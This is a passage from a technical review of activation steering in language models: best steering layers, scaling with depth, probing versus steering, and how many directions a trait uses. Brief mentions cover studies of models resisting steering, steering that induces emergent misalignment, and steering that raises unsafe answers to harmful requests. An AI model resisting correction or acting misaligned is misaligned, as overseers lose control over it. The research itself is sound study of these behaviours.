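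Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, $\mathrm{norm}$ is the rescaling that precedes it, $t_i$ is the correct word for prompt $i$, and the bracket equals 1 when the two words match. So $A_{\text{lin}}$ is the share of prompts the model would get right if it stopped at layer $\ell$. In Gemma 2 2B, $A_{\text{lin}}$ is zero up to layer 15 for all five groups and rises sharply between layers 18 and 24.

Within each group of prompts, the rank correlation between $A_{\text{lin}}$ and the steering effect across layers was between 0.72 and 0.87. Both rise with depth, and the pooled correlation fell to 0.51 after Billa controlled for depth. Billa also compared 24 pairs of opposed concepts, such as Europe and Asia. The peak value of $A_{\text{lin}}$ predicted how well a concept could be steered, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Many concepts score near zero on both measures, which raises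 the correlation. Among concepts with a peak above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, but at least 0.84 in the other three models.

Billa compared models of different sizes within Pythia, an open model family, using 23 of the concept pairs. A concept counted as steerable if its peak $A_{\text{lin}}$ exceeded 0.1.

| Pythia model | Mean peak $A_{\text{lin}}$ | Mean steering effect | Steerable concepts | Correlation |
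|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.055 | 0.011 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 410M | 0.075 | 0.038 | 6 | 0.71 |
| 1B | 0.087 | 0.022 | 7 | 0.68 |
| 2.8B | 0.111 | 0.030 | 9 | 0.86 |
| 6.9B | 0.118 | 0.037 | 9 | 0.86 |

In larger models, more concepts align with the output, and the measure predicts steering better. The steering effect shows no clear trend with size beyond the smallest model. These figures don't measure which layer works best.

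$A_{\text{lin}}$ probably would not work for character. Both it and Billa's measure of success depend on the output matrix favouring one particular word, and traits such as malice and warmth have no such word. The closest case in the paper is refusal in Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model. At layers 0 to 2, the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests 65% to 88% of the time, but steering had no effect or the wrong one. From layer 8 onwards, both separation and steering were strong. Separation tracked steering closely in this case, with a rank correlation of 0.945. This may be because Billa measured separation along the same vector used for steering, whereas a freely trained probe can use any difference between the groups.

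### Early vectors change direction

Later layers determine whether a direction has any effect. Let $f_\ell$ be what layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream. A push $\boldsymbol{\delta}_\ell$ that enters the layer comes out as

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}_{\ell+1} = \boldsymbol{\delta}_\ell + f_\ell(\mathbf{h}_\ell + \boldsymbol{\delta}_\ell) - f_\ell(\mathbf{h}_\ell).$$

Steering adds a vector to the activations at one layer. The next layer passes that vector on and adds any change the vector caused in its own output. This change can strengthen the original vector, cancel it or turn it in a new direction. A probe can read a trait if the activations differ along some direction, but steering along that direction also requires the remaining layers to turn the added vector into words that express the trait.

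An early push goes through this step many times, so one explanation for weak early steering is that the push is lost before it reaches the output. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering towards happiness at a single layer, with a probe's weights as the vector, did not change the model's behaviour. Probes at later layers could detect the push for only a few layers. Steering a range of layers instead had an effect that lasted to the output. The paper attributes the loss to self-repair, in which later layers undo a disturbance. But a probe measures only one fixed direction, so it would also miss a push that had turned to a different direction.

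Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such turning in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They trained each vector by reinforcement learning, rather than extracting it from contrasting answers, so that adding it at a given layer made a model better at mathematics. They then compared the push it caused at later layers with the vectors trained for those layers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the cosine similarity between the push from layer 0 and the vector for layer 1 was 0.31. It fell to 0.08 at layer 14 and 0.02 at layer 25, where the two were almost at right angles.

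Even so, the early vectors worked. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. "Sampled" means the model drew each token at random according to its probability, and "greedy" means it always took the most likely token. Brackets give the best layer in each column.

| Vector added at | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama 3.1 8B, sampled | Llama 3.1 8B, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
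| No layer | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| First layer | 35.1 | 37.4 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| Best layer | 40.1 (16) | 43.9 (15) | 24.7 (9) | 26.6 (10) |
| Second-last layer | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |

The first-layer vector achieved 66% to 81% of the best layer's improvement in Qwen and 41% to 72% in Llama. Turning did not destroy its effect either. At the end of the Qwen model, the average pushes produced by vectors from every layer except the last pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75.

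These results rule out the simplest version of the explanation, that nothing added at an early layer can affect the output. A vector added early can do so if it suits the computation in later layers, and training finds such a vector. A difference in means only records how activations differ at that layer. In early layers, it may mostly reflect the wording of the answers used to build it, which later layers need not use as evidence of character. This is conjecture, and Sinii and colleagues studied mathematics, where a change in working style may be enough to raise accuracy. A direct test would be to train a separate trait vector at each layer and compare it with the difference in means.

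### Late vectors mostly change the next word

After the last layer, only the output step remains. A vector added at the last layer raises the scores of certain tokens by roughly the same amount in any context, so it can change word choice but not the reasoning that led to it.

Sinii and colleagues found that their last-layer vector in Qwen mainly raised the probability of starting the answer with "To". Putting that word at the start of the answer without any steering gave about three-quarters of the vector's improvement. In Llama the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was smaller. Since each chosen word becomes part of the context for the next, even a crude change to word probabilities can affect a whole answer.

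The limit applies mainly to the end of the network. When the vector had one more layer to pass through, accuracy under sampling rose from 29.4 to 36.9 in Qwen and from 14.7 to 20.1 in Llama. In Qwen, most of the second-last vector's effect came through that layer's feed-forward network, and attention patterns changed little.

Joy steering at layer 27 of 28 in Wang and colleagues' experiment may have failed because too little computation remained after that layer. This cannot by itself explain why Raj's best steering layers in Llama 3.1 8B lie at or before the halfway point, with at least 15 layers still to run, since a vector added at layer 20 would also have plenty of computation after it.

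### After meaning, before words

Another explanation is that a vector added at a middle layer takes effect after the model has assembled the meaning of the context but before it has selected its output words. Wang and colleagues found some support for this in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Using the logit lens, they found that the word for the target emotion ranked around ten-thousandth in the vocabulary until layer 22, then jumped to the top at layer 23. Steering worked best at layer 19, and probe accuracy had nearly levelled off by layer 20. On their account, layer 19 holds a stable representation that the model can still revise.

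They turned the idea into a formula for the steering effect at layer $\ell$:

$$\text{effect}(\ell) \propto \max(0,\; r_\ell - \theta)\,\times\,\max(0,\; L - \ell - \tau)$$

Here $r_\ell$ is probe accuracy and $L$ is the index of the last layer. The first factor requires accuracy above a threshold $\theta$, and the second requires more than $\tau$ remaining layers. The formula gives the correct peak layer for Qwen and is off by one layer for Phi-4. For MiniCPM, it gives layer 10, but the measured peak is layer 19.

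Neither the successes nor the failure is strong evidence. Wang and colleagues fitted $\theta$ and $\tau$ separately to each model, so they had two adjustable numbers to match each peak. In MiniCPM, steering towards joy at four layers at once had no detectable effect, so the peak at layer 19 may be noise.

Billa's results seem to contradict the idea that trait steering peaks between the layers that represent meaning and those that choose words. Single concepts became steerable only in late layers, where the logit lens could already read the answer, yet joy steering had faded by then. This may be because a vector for "Paris" can promote one word directly, while later layers must convert a malice vector into different words for each conversation. That would explain why steering peaks earlier for traits than for single words, and it fits Raj's results. But the comparison spans different models,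 directions and measures of success. The idea remains a conjecture without a study that steers both kinds of vector at every layer of one model.

### When a probe chooses the layer

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, chose their steering layers by how well they could read each trait. They trained a probe for each Big Five trait and used its weights as the steering vector. One of their selection scores is the Fisher ratio,

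$$F(\ell) = \frac{(\mu_{+} - \mu_{-})^2}{\sigma_{+}^2 + \sigma_{-}^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the projections for high-trait and low-trait text. A high ratio means that the two groups barely overlap. For agreeableness in Mistral 7B, they compared the probe's accuracy across layers and selected layer 20 of 32.

Layer 20 is at least five layers beyond Raj's best layers for the same model family. Raj tested other behaviours, so agreeableness could peak later. But Feng and colleagues' sweep of Qwen2.5-7B showed that missing the best layer by that much can make steering considerably worse. Steering at layer 20 of Mistral 7B did change agreeableness in the intended direction, but Hoppe and colleagues did not compare the effect with steering at other layers, so they could have missed a better one.

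The researchers' method did better than choosing layers at random. In Llama 3 8B, they tried to simultaneously raise extraversion and neuroticism and lower agreeableness, each measured on a five-point scale.

| Layers | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| Random | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 |
| Chosen by the method | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 |

However, Hoppe and colleagues excluded the first and last few layers before computing any ratio, because they expected steering to work poorly there. If the random layers came from the whole network, part of the chosen layers' advantage may come from that exclusion. Comparing the chosen layers with random middle layers would show how much the reading score contributes.

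Choosing a steering layer by probe accuracy works much better for some tasks than for others, even within one model. In Gemma 2 2B, Billa found that the layer with the best probe accuracy gave 87% of the best possible steering effect for arithmetic, 40% for geography and 1% for sequences. Choosing the layer by $A_{\text{lin}}$ instead gave at least 99% for all five groups of prompts, provided the final layer was excluded. The match between probing and steering layers also varies in speech models. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) used steering to reduce transcription errors. For speaker sex in Whisper, the best layer was 9 for probing and 23 for steering, and the two rankings of layers were unrelated. For speaker age in HuBERT, the best layers were 13 and 12, and the rankings largely agreed.

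A high probe score does not guarantee that steering will work. In medical language models, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no relation between a probe's confidence about a case and the effect of steering on it (correlation −0.002). About 88% of the signal in the steering vector overlapped with computation the model needed for the task, and erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Moving to another layer may not help in such a case, because the direction that reveals the problem also helps the model reach correct answers.

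For personality traits, probe scores can still rule out layers where a trait barely registers. The remaining candidates still need a steering test.

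## Does the best layer move in deeper models?

Feng et al. and Raj found their best steering layers in models with 28 or 32 layers. Larger models are usually deeper (Llama 3 70B has 80 layers), and testing every layer of one takes far more computing time. A rule that predicted the best layer from a model's depth would save much of that time.

The best layer might keep its index, so that layer 15 is best in a model of any depth. That would make sense if a model needs a set number of steps to work out what sort of character it is playing and spends extra layers on something else. It might instead keep its relative depth, as if extra layers stretched every stage of processing equally, which is the usual assumption in practice (for example in *Persona Non Grata* (2026)). Or it might move to a different relative depth. If $L$ is the number of layers and $\ell^{*}$ the best one, a single formula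 covers all three hypotheses:

$$\ell^{*} = k\,L^{\beta}$$

If the exponent $\beta$ is 0, the best layer has the same index in models of any depth, and if it is 1, the best layer has the same relative depth. If $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the best layer in a deeper model has a higher index but a smaller relative depth.

Only comparisons within one model family can test whether the best layer moves in deeper models. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) swept every layer of two models and chose layer 13 for Llama 2 7B and layer 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B, which has 40 layers. The relative depth is greater in the deeper model (0.53, compared with 0.41), but the difference could easily come from the model family, because Raj found an even larger gap between Llama and Qwen models of about the same size.

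### Llama 3 with 32 and 80 layers

The closest thing to a test on character traits comes from Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), who steered Llama 3 8B and 70B at different layers in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*. They tested the Big Five traits, political bias and safety-related behaviours such as honesty and power-seeking. They built their vectors from opposed answers to multiple-choice questions, added them at one layer at a time with coefficients of 1 and −1, and measured the change in how often the model chose the answer that matched the behaviour.

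Averaged over all behaviours, steering worked best at layer 15 of 32 in the 8B model and at layer 29 of 80 in the 70B model. The table compares the 70B result with what different rules predict from the 8B result.

| Rule | Best layer in the 70B model | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Same index as in the 8B model | 15 | 0.19 |
| **Measured** | **29** | **0.36** |
| Same relative depth | 37 or 38 | 0.47 |
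| Same number of layers still to run | 63 | 0.79 |

The measured layer is about 60% of the way from the fixed-index prediction to the proportional one, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.72. The prediction in the last row, which assumes that steering needs only a fixed number of later layers to take effect, is off by 34 layers.

The exponent is only a rough guide, because the formula has two adjustable numbers and can fit any two models perfectly. The result also depends heavily on which layer is used for the 8B model. In Llama 3.1 8B, Raj's best layers for seven behaviours ranged from 12 to 16, with a median of 13. Starting from layer 13, a proportional rule predicts layer 32 or 33 in the 70B model, only three or four layers from the measured peak, and the exponent rises to 0.88. Starting from layer 16, the exponent falls to 0.65. Using the same layer number in both models is far off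 in every case, but the proportional rule may be nearly right.

Two other large models also responded best to steering before the halfway point, though in both cases the researchers tried few alternatives. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies how models resist steering and correct themselves. It reports better results, meaning clearer examples of resistance, at layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B (0.41 of its depth) than at layer 50, but the researchers chose the layer after seeing the results. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested only four groups of layers in Qwen3.5-27B and found that a misalignment direction worked best at layers 22 to 25 of 64.

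Another weakness of the Llama 3 sweeps is that they measure answers to questions much like those used to build the vectors. Hao and colleagues also wrote 540 questions closer to ordinary use, some open-ended and some offering a choice. Steering had no clear effect in the intended direction on these questions in either model. Hao and colleagues do not report a layer sweep on them, so another layer might have worked better. Layers 15 and 29 are therefore the best for changing multiple-choice answers but may not be the best for changing character in conversation.

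### Refusal in three sizes of Llama 2

Comparing three model sizes is a better test than comparing two. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested steering at every layer of Llama 2 7B (32 layers), 13B (40 layers) and 70B (80 layers). They studied refusal rather than a character trait. Each test item offered a refusal and a compliant answer, and they measured how much steering changed the probability of the refusal.

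Steering had the most effect about 0.4 of the way through the network, or at roughly layers 13, 16 and 32, which favours the proportional rule. Raj also found that layer 13 was best for refusal in Llama 2 7B, which independently supports the smallest model's result. "About 0.4" could include the 0.36 from Llama 3 70B, so the two Llama studies disagree mostly about the smaller models, where Hao and colleagues' peak at 0.47 is a little later than the others.

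Ali and colleagues also noticed that the best layers for increasing and for decreasing refusal were closer together in larger models: two layers apart in the 7B model, one apart in the 13B model and identical in the 70B model. They suggest that larger models may allow more precise steering. With three models and differences this small, the pattern could easily be chance.

Their more prominent finding is that steering gets weaker as models grow. They summarise it with a curve for the peak effect $y$ in a model with $x$ billion parameters:

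$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

The curve gives 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B. Ali and colleagues fitted its three numbers (0.081, 2.4 and 0.42) to three model sizes. A curve like this can pass through almost any three falling values, so the good fit doesn't show whether the formula is right, and there was no fourth model to check it against. The curve also fails below about 2.3 billion parameters, where it predicts that steering changes a probability by more than 1, which is impossible.

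Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it. The decline does not fit this explanation well, since nearly all of it happens between 7B and 13B, which differ by only 8 layers, and almost none between 13B and 70B, which differ by 40.

A simpler possibility is that the larger models were steered less strongly relative to their activations. Ali and colleagues scaled each vector to the typical length of the difference vectors, which does not necessarily grow in proportion to the length of the activations. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, steering in the intended direction helped up to a coefficient of about 2 in Llama 3 8B and about 6 in the 70B model, and both models reached the same peak effect. Comparing them only at a coefficient of 1 could have made the larger model seem harder to steer.

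The only figures on how strongly steering shifts actual traits within one model family cover two sizes. Bhandari and colleagues steered the Big Five in two models they call Ministral 8B and Ministral 24B, using the method that combines a fixed layer with a prompt-specific one. The table gives the gap between high-trait and low-trait steering on their five-point scale.

| Trait | Ministral 8B | Ministral 24B |
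|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Extraversion | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Neuroticism | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| **Average** | **2.3** | **2.5** |

Three traits became harder to steer and two became easier. The rise in the average comes entirely from neuroticism. These results fit poorly with a general law that steering effects decline as models grow, particularly one in which the effect more than halves between 7B and 13B.

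### Comparing pushes of equal strength

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) directly supports the suspicion that raw steering strengths distort comparisons between model sizes. The paper audits 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, by steering them towards concepts such as Paris or Einstein. With an ordinary procedure (an unscaled vector, a fixed coefficient and a fixed layer), steering seemed to become steadily more effective with size across five Qwen3 models. Ali and colleagues had found the opposite trend with refusal.

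Wu and colleagues compared the strength of their vectors across models by dividing each vector's length by the typical length of the activations. The ratio varied between 0.12 and 0.27 across the Qwen3 models, with no clear relation to model size, so the same coefficient added a vector more than twice as long, relative to the activations, in one model as in another. To correct for this, they scaled each added vector to a fixed fraction of the activation length, much as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did for training snapshots.

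They made two other changes. First, they paired each concept with a control, such as Paris with Tokyo, and measured how much steering raised the log probability of words for the target relative to words for the control. Second, they chose the layer and strength separately for each model instead of fixing them in advance. They tried every combination of three relative depths and five strengths on 18 of the 24 concepts, picked the best one, and measured its effect on the other six. A concept passed if its own vector favoured the target, the control's vector favoured the control, and random vectors favoured neither.

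| Qwen3 model | Concepts passing, fixed layer and strength | Concepts passing, selected layer and strength | Average effect, selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| 4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| 8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
| 14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

The fixed setting used a relative depth of two-thirds and a push as long as the activation. Even with the push scaled properly, it gives the impression that steering collapses in larger models. That impression largely disappears once each model gets its own setting. (The fixed results also come from a smaller set of concepts, so the first two columns are not strictly comparable.)

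After these corrections, the effect rises by 0.31 for each doubling in size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. The trend is not statistically significant, and the slope is small compared with the average effect of about 12.

This interval is probably too narrow. It reflects how much the result depends on the choice of concepts, but the five models also differ in ways unrelated to size. The effect falls from 17.2 to 6.9 between 1.7B and 4B, then nearly doubles at 8B. An ordinary regression through the five averages accounts for this scatter and gives an interval of roughly −4 to +4. Wu and colleagues got a similarly wide interval, −2.87 to +4.05, when they repeated the analysis with half as many prompts. The results are therefore compatible with no trend, a substantial rise or a substantial fall.

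Unscaled vectors alone don't explain the apparent rise either. Wu and colleagues found no significant trend when they kept the unscaled vectors and the fixed layer but used the target-and-control score. They conclude that the original trend required three flaws together: unscaled vectors, a fixed setting, and a score based on the first token of the target word.

Their results show that a fixed coefficient can produce a trend with size where none exists. They do not show that Ali and colleagues were wrong about refusal, which is a different behaviour in a different model family. The same audit gives an average effect of 11.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.5 for the 70B model, but this decline may only reflect which layers were tested. To save computing time, Wu and colleagues tested models of 24B and above only at relative depths of 0.67 and 0.8, whereas Hao and colleagues found the best layer of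 Llama 3 70B at 0.36.

### Why tests with single words favour late layers

All five Qwen3 models did best at a relative depth of 0.8, much later than the 0.36 to 0.47 in the Llama 3 sweeps. But 0.8 was the latest of the three depths tested, after 0.4 and 0.6. In a finer sweep of four models, which went up to 0.9, the effect still rose with depth and peaked late.

This offers some evidence about the three hypotheses, at least for words. A relative depth of 0.8 is layer 22 in the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 28 layers, and layer 32 in the 14B model, which has 40. If the best layer's index stayed fixed at 22, its relative depth in the 14B model would be 0.55, and the procedure should have picked 0.6. But the two models differ little in number of layers and the depth options are widely spaced, so an exponent somewhat below 1 would give the same choices.

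The scoring probably explains why the peak is so late. Suppose that $\mathbf{w}_T$ and $\mathbf{w}_C$ are the rows of the output matrix for the target word and the control word. If the final rescaling step is ignored, adding a vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ after the last layer changes the score by

$$\Delta\bigl(\log p_T - \log p_C\bigr) = (\mathbf{w}_T - \mathbf{w}_C)\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}.$$

A late vector therefore scores highly if it points towards the output weights for "Paris" and away from those for "Tokyo", even if the model never uses the concept of Paris. An earlier vector has to pass through many more layers before it reaches the output, which fits Billa's finding that single-word concepts became steerable only in late layers.

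This shortcut does not work for traits. The multiple-choice tests in the Llama studies score a single token, the letter of the chosen answer. But the letter that matches the behaviour varies from question to question, so a vector that promotes "A" gains nothing on average. To do well, steering has to act before the model selects an answer. This may be why the best layer is earlier on those tests than on the word tests.

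Wu and colleagues' results by category suggest the same. In Qwen3-8B, the average effect was 20.4 for objects, 17.4 for people and 14.6 for cities, but only 7.5 for abstract ideas such as freedom and justice. Traits are more like abstract ideas than objects, so their best layer could well be earlier than 0.8, as it was in Qwen2.5-7B, where Raj and Feng and colleagues found it between 0.61 and 0.71.

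### Reading truth in seven sizes of Qwen2.5

The most complete series of model sizes within one family comes from a study of reading representations, not steering them. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu (a different Wu) and Wei (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in seven sizes of Qwen2.5. They trained a separate probe on the last token at every layer, using 100,000 labelled examples, and compared the errors.

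| Qwen2.5 model | Layers | Hidden size | Best layer for reading truth | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 896 | 16 | 0.67 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 1,536 | 18 | 0.64 |
| 3B | 36 | 2,048 | 27 | 0.75 |
| 7B | 28 | 3,584 | 19 | 0.68 |
| 14B | 48 | 5,120 | 31 | 0.65 |
| 32B | 64 | 5,120 | 45 | 0.70 |
| 72B | 80 | 8,192 | 64 | 0.80 |

The best layer stays between 0.64 and 0.80 of the way through the model as the number of layers more than triples. Fitting the formula to all seven models gives an exponent of about 1.1, which means the best layer's index grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than staying fixed.

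In this family, the best layer for reading truth rises with the number of layers and hardly changes with width. The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, and their best layers are 18 and 19, although the 7B model is more than twice as wide. The 3B model has fewer parameters than the 7B model but eight more layers, and its best layer is 27. The 14B and 32B models have the same width, but the 14B model has 48 layers and a best layer of 31, while the 32B model has 64 layers and a best layer of 45.

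The exact layers are less certain than the table suggests, because probes work almost equally well over much of the network. In the three models that *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared, accuracy varied by at most 0.04 from three-eighths of the depth upwards. Wu and Wei measured error as the chance that the probe misranks a random pair of one true and one false statement. Switching from the last layer to the best one reduced this error by 0.084 in the 0.5B model but only 0.018 in the 72B model. The apparent shift to 0.80 in the largest model may therefore mean little.

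We don't know whether steering follows the same rule, because the best layers for reading and steering differed in Wang and colleagues' emotion experiments.

### Emotion words in Gemma 2

In another model family, Gemma 2, even a result based on reading activations does not change smoothly with model size. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotions from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at 2B, 9B and 27B. The vectors came from about 205,000 short stories, each written to depict one emotion.

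To find the layer where these vectors line up with the model's vocabulary, Hollowell applied the final output step to the vector at each layer, as the logit lens does with ordinary activations. This ranks all 256,000 tokens. Hollowell counted the emotion words as readable once the median rank of the 140 single-token emotion names was better than 10,000, or roughly the top 4%.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
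|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 | 46 |
| First layer where emotion words are readable | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Layer where the arrangement of emotions settles | 7 | 9 or 10 | 23 |
| Relative depth of that layer | 0.27 | 0.21 to 0.24 | 0.50 |

(Hollowell calls the output of the first layer layer 0. The figures hold for both versions of each model, and the range for the 9B model covers the difference between them.)

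In the 2B and 9B models, the median emotion word ranks between about 3,700 and 5,100 at layer 0 and stays in the top 10,000 throughout. In the 27B models, its rank starts near 128,000, as expected by chance. It is still about 25,000 at layer 21, then falls at layer 23 to about 6,300 in the base model and 3,700 in the tuned one. This onset stayed at layer 23 in 500 repetitions with different samples of the neutral text that Hollowell used to remove irrelevant variation from the vectors.

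Hollowell separately measured how emotions are arranged by comparing the similarities between all pairs of emotion vectors at each layer with those at a reference layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The point where the two patterns become nearly identical also comes much later in the 27B models.

Depth cannot explain either jump, since the 27B model has only four more layers than the 9B model. The 27B model is also wider, and Google trained it without the teacher model used for the two smaller ones. Because it is the only model after the jump, there is no way to tell which difference matters.

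The layer at which emotion words become readable in the 27B models also depends on the threshold. It is layer 29 with a stricter limit of 1,000 and layer 34 with a limit of 100. The words therefore first become faintly readable at layer 23 and come near the top of the list much later.

Hollowell's projection shows whether a vector resembles the output weights for a word, whereas steering can also work through the layers that follow. In this test, Hollowell did not add the vectors to a running model to see whether its answers changed. The result therefore does not show that steering towards an emotion must start at layer 23 in the 27B model, or that it would work at layer 0 in the smaller ones. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, joy steering worked best several layers before the logit lens could pick out the emotion word. A vector that does not resemble the output weights for its emotion word can still carry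 information about emotion. Even before the first layer of the 27B model, the arrangement of the emotion vectors reflects how pleasant or unpleasant people rate each emotion.

### What a trait sweep would need to show

No published study appears to report the best steering layer for character traits in three or more sizes of one model family. Hao and colleagues included the Big Five traits, but they tested only two sizes and averaged the traits with other behaviours. Ali and colleagues tested three sizes but studied refusal. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which covers many behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, lists model size and choice of layer among the factors it did not test. The raw data for such a comparison may already exist, because Blas and colleagues steered Big Five traits layer by layer in 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

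Qwen2.5 would be a good family for such a test, as it was for probes, because its depth and width do not always rise together. The hypotheses also predict very different best layers for its largest model. Feng and colleagues found that layer 20 was the best of the five they tried in the 7B model. In the 72B model, a fixed index would again give layer 20, the exponent from the Llama 3 sweeps would give about layer 43, and a proportional rule would give layer 57. Even a coarse sweep could distinguish these if the researchers scaled each push to the length of the activations and tried several strengths at each layer.

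So far, the evidence is strongest against using the same layer index at every model size. That approach fails for the mixed behaviours in Llama 3, for refusal in Llama 2 and for reading truth in Qwen2.5. Using the same relative depth is a much better first guess. In the two Llama families, the best layer of the 70B model was at a relative depth of about 0.36 to 0.4, so a search in a 70B model should include layers somewhat earlier than the relative depth of an 8B model's best layer would predict.

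## Is one trait one direction or several?

There is good evidence that steering a model along a single direction is often enough to produce a trait. The evidence that the model represents the trait along only that direction is much weaker, because a model that uses several directions could still respond to steering along one of them.

### What would count as evidence

Three tests help determine whether a trait is one direction or several. The sufficiency test shows whether adding one vector produces the trait. In the removal test, researchers delete the component along that vector and check whether a probe can still detect the trait in what remains. The added-effect test shows whether steering along other directions changes the trait in ways that steering harder along the original vector does not. A trait is strictly one-dimensional only if one vector produces it, a probe cannot detect it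 after that component is deleted, and steering along other directions has no additional effect on it.

The three-coordinate model from the worked example shows why a direction that passes the sufficiency test may not pass the removal test. Its average activation was (4, 2, 3) for malicious answers and (2, 1, 1) for harmless ones. Suppose later layers use only the first coordinate to produce malicious text. Adding (2, 0, 0) is then enough to make the model malicious. But if we delete the first coordinate, the other two still average (2, 3) for malicious answers and (1, 1) for harmless ones, so a probe can still detect malice, even though these coordinates have no effect on behaviour. If later layers also used the third coordinate, increasing it would make the model more malicious too, and malice would have two causal directions.

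The removal test has a trap of its own. Suppose researchers delete the component along the full difference in means, $\mathbf{v} = (2,1,2)$. Both averages become (4/9, 2/9, −5/9). This happens with any data, because the deletion $P$ removes exactly the vector by which the averages differ:

$$P\mathbf{m}^{+} - P\mathbf{m}^{-} = P\mathbf{v} = 0$$

If a deletion leaves two groups of equal size with the same average, logistic regression, the most common linear probe, can do no better than guess on those examples. This follows mathematically from the equal averages, so the probe's failure is not evidence of how many directions the model uses.

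Non-linear probes can still detect a trait after its average direction is removed. Suppose flattery shifts a two-coordinate activation by (1, 1) and giving in to a false claim shifts it by (1, −1). If both are equally common, the average shift for sycophancy is (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves one coordinate, which is 1 for flattering answers, −1 for answers that give in and 0 for neutral answers. The sycophantic answers average zero, like the neutral ones, so logistic regression fails, but a probe that measures distance from zero separates them perfectly.

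### Five traits, five directions

For character traits, the one-direction view rests mainly on work with the Big Five. In their regressions on Llama 3.3 70B, Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all fictional characters with the same score $s$ on a trait, and fitted

$$s = \mathbf{w}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{h}} + b,$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation, $b$ a constant and $\mathbf{w}$ the trait direction. At layer 18, the directions for different traits had little cross-talk, meaning that their inner products were small. Directions for the same trait roughly agreed whether the activations came from the prompt or the answer. The directions along which activations varied most were nearly at right angles to the trait directions at the last token of the prompt, and they did not steer reliably.

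Low cross-talk is weak evidence because we would expect near-orthogonality by default: two unrelated directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.01. The agreement between prompt and answer is more informative, because chance would not produce it. Neither result shows that a trait has only one direction, since a regression returns one however the model represents the trait. Many other directions would also fit the data equally well. Ten questionnaire items scored from 1 to 5 allow only 41 different totals, so pooling over the ten questions Frising and Balcells put to the model gives at most 410 averages to determine 8,192 coefficients.

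Frising and Balcells found that steering had little effect on open-ended answers. It did change which statements the model picked from a list, but not when the prompt described an extraverted character, at any strength they tried. They suggest that a trait may occupy a small subspace instead of a single line, which could explain why one vector did so little in open-ended answers. Their method could be a simpler explanation. They added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, whereas the usual method adds it at every token the model generates. They also judged the open-ended answers by reading them, without a score that might have picked up small changes.

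Feng and colleagues tested whether steering one trait changes another. In Qwen2.5-7B, they kept the outgoing vector's coefficient at 1 and varied the compassionate vector's from −1 to 2. The table shows the judge's scores out of 100 at layer 20.

| Compassion coefficient | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.2 | 85.3 |
| 0 | 85.0 | 91.0 |
| 1 | 85.6 | 96.2 |
| 2 | 86.1 | 98.4 |

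They repeated the test at layers 18 to 22. On average, each unit of compassion changed agreeableness by 5.3 points and extraversion by 0.6. (The same runs narrow down the best layer for one trait. With compassion at 0, extraversion scored 80.9, 83.2, 85.0, 84.0 and 80.1 at layers 18 to 22, so layer 20 is the peak for outgoingness.)

The side effect is small but probably real, because extraversion rose with every step in compassion at all five layers. It might look larger relative to the intended effect if agreeableness did not start at 91, where it has little room to rise. Feng and colleagues tested only this pair. The nervous and careless vectors, which they found to point partly the same way, would be a harder test. Their vectors also affected behaviour outside the Big Five. Without steering, 25.3% of a set of harmful requests got an unsafe answer. Steering towards inventiveness raised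 this share to 29.8%, and steering towards consistency lowered it to 20.5%.

Even perfect independence between traits would leave the number of directions per trait open.

### Peeling off one direction at a time

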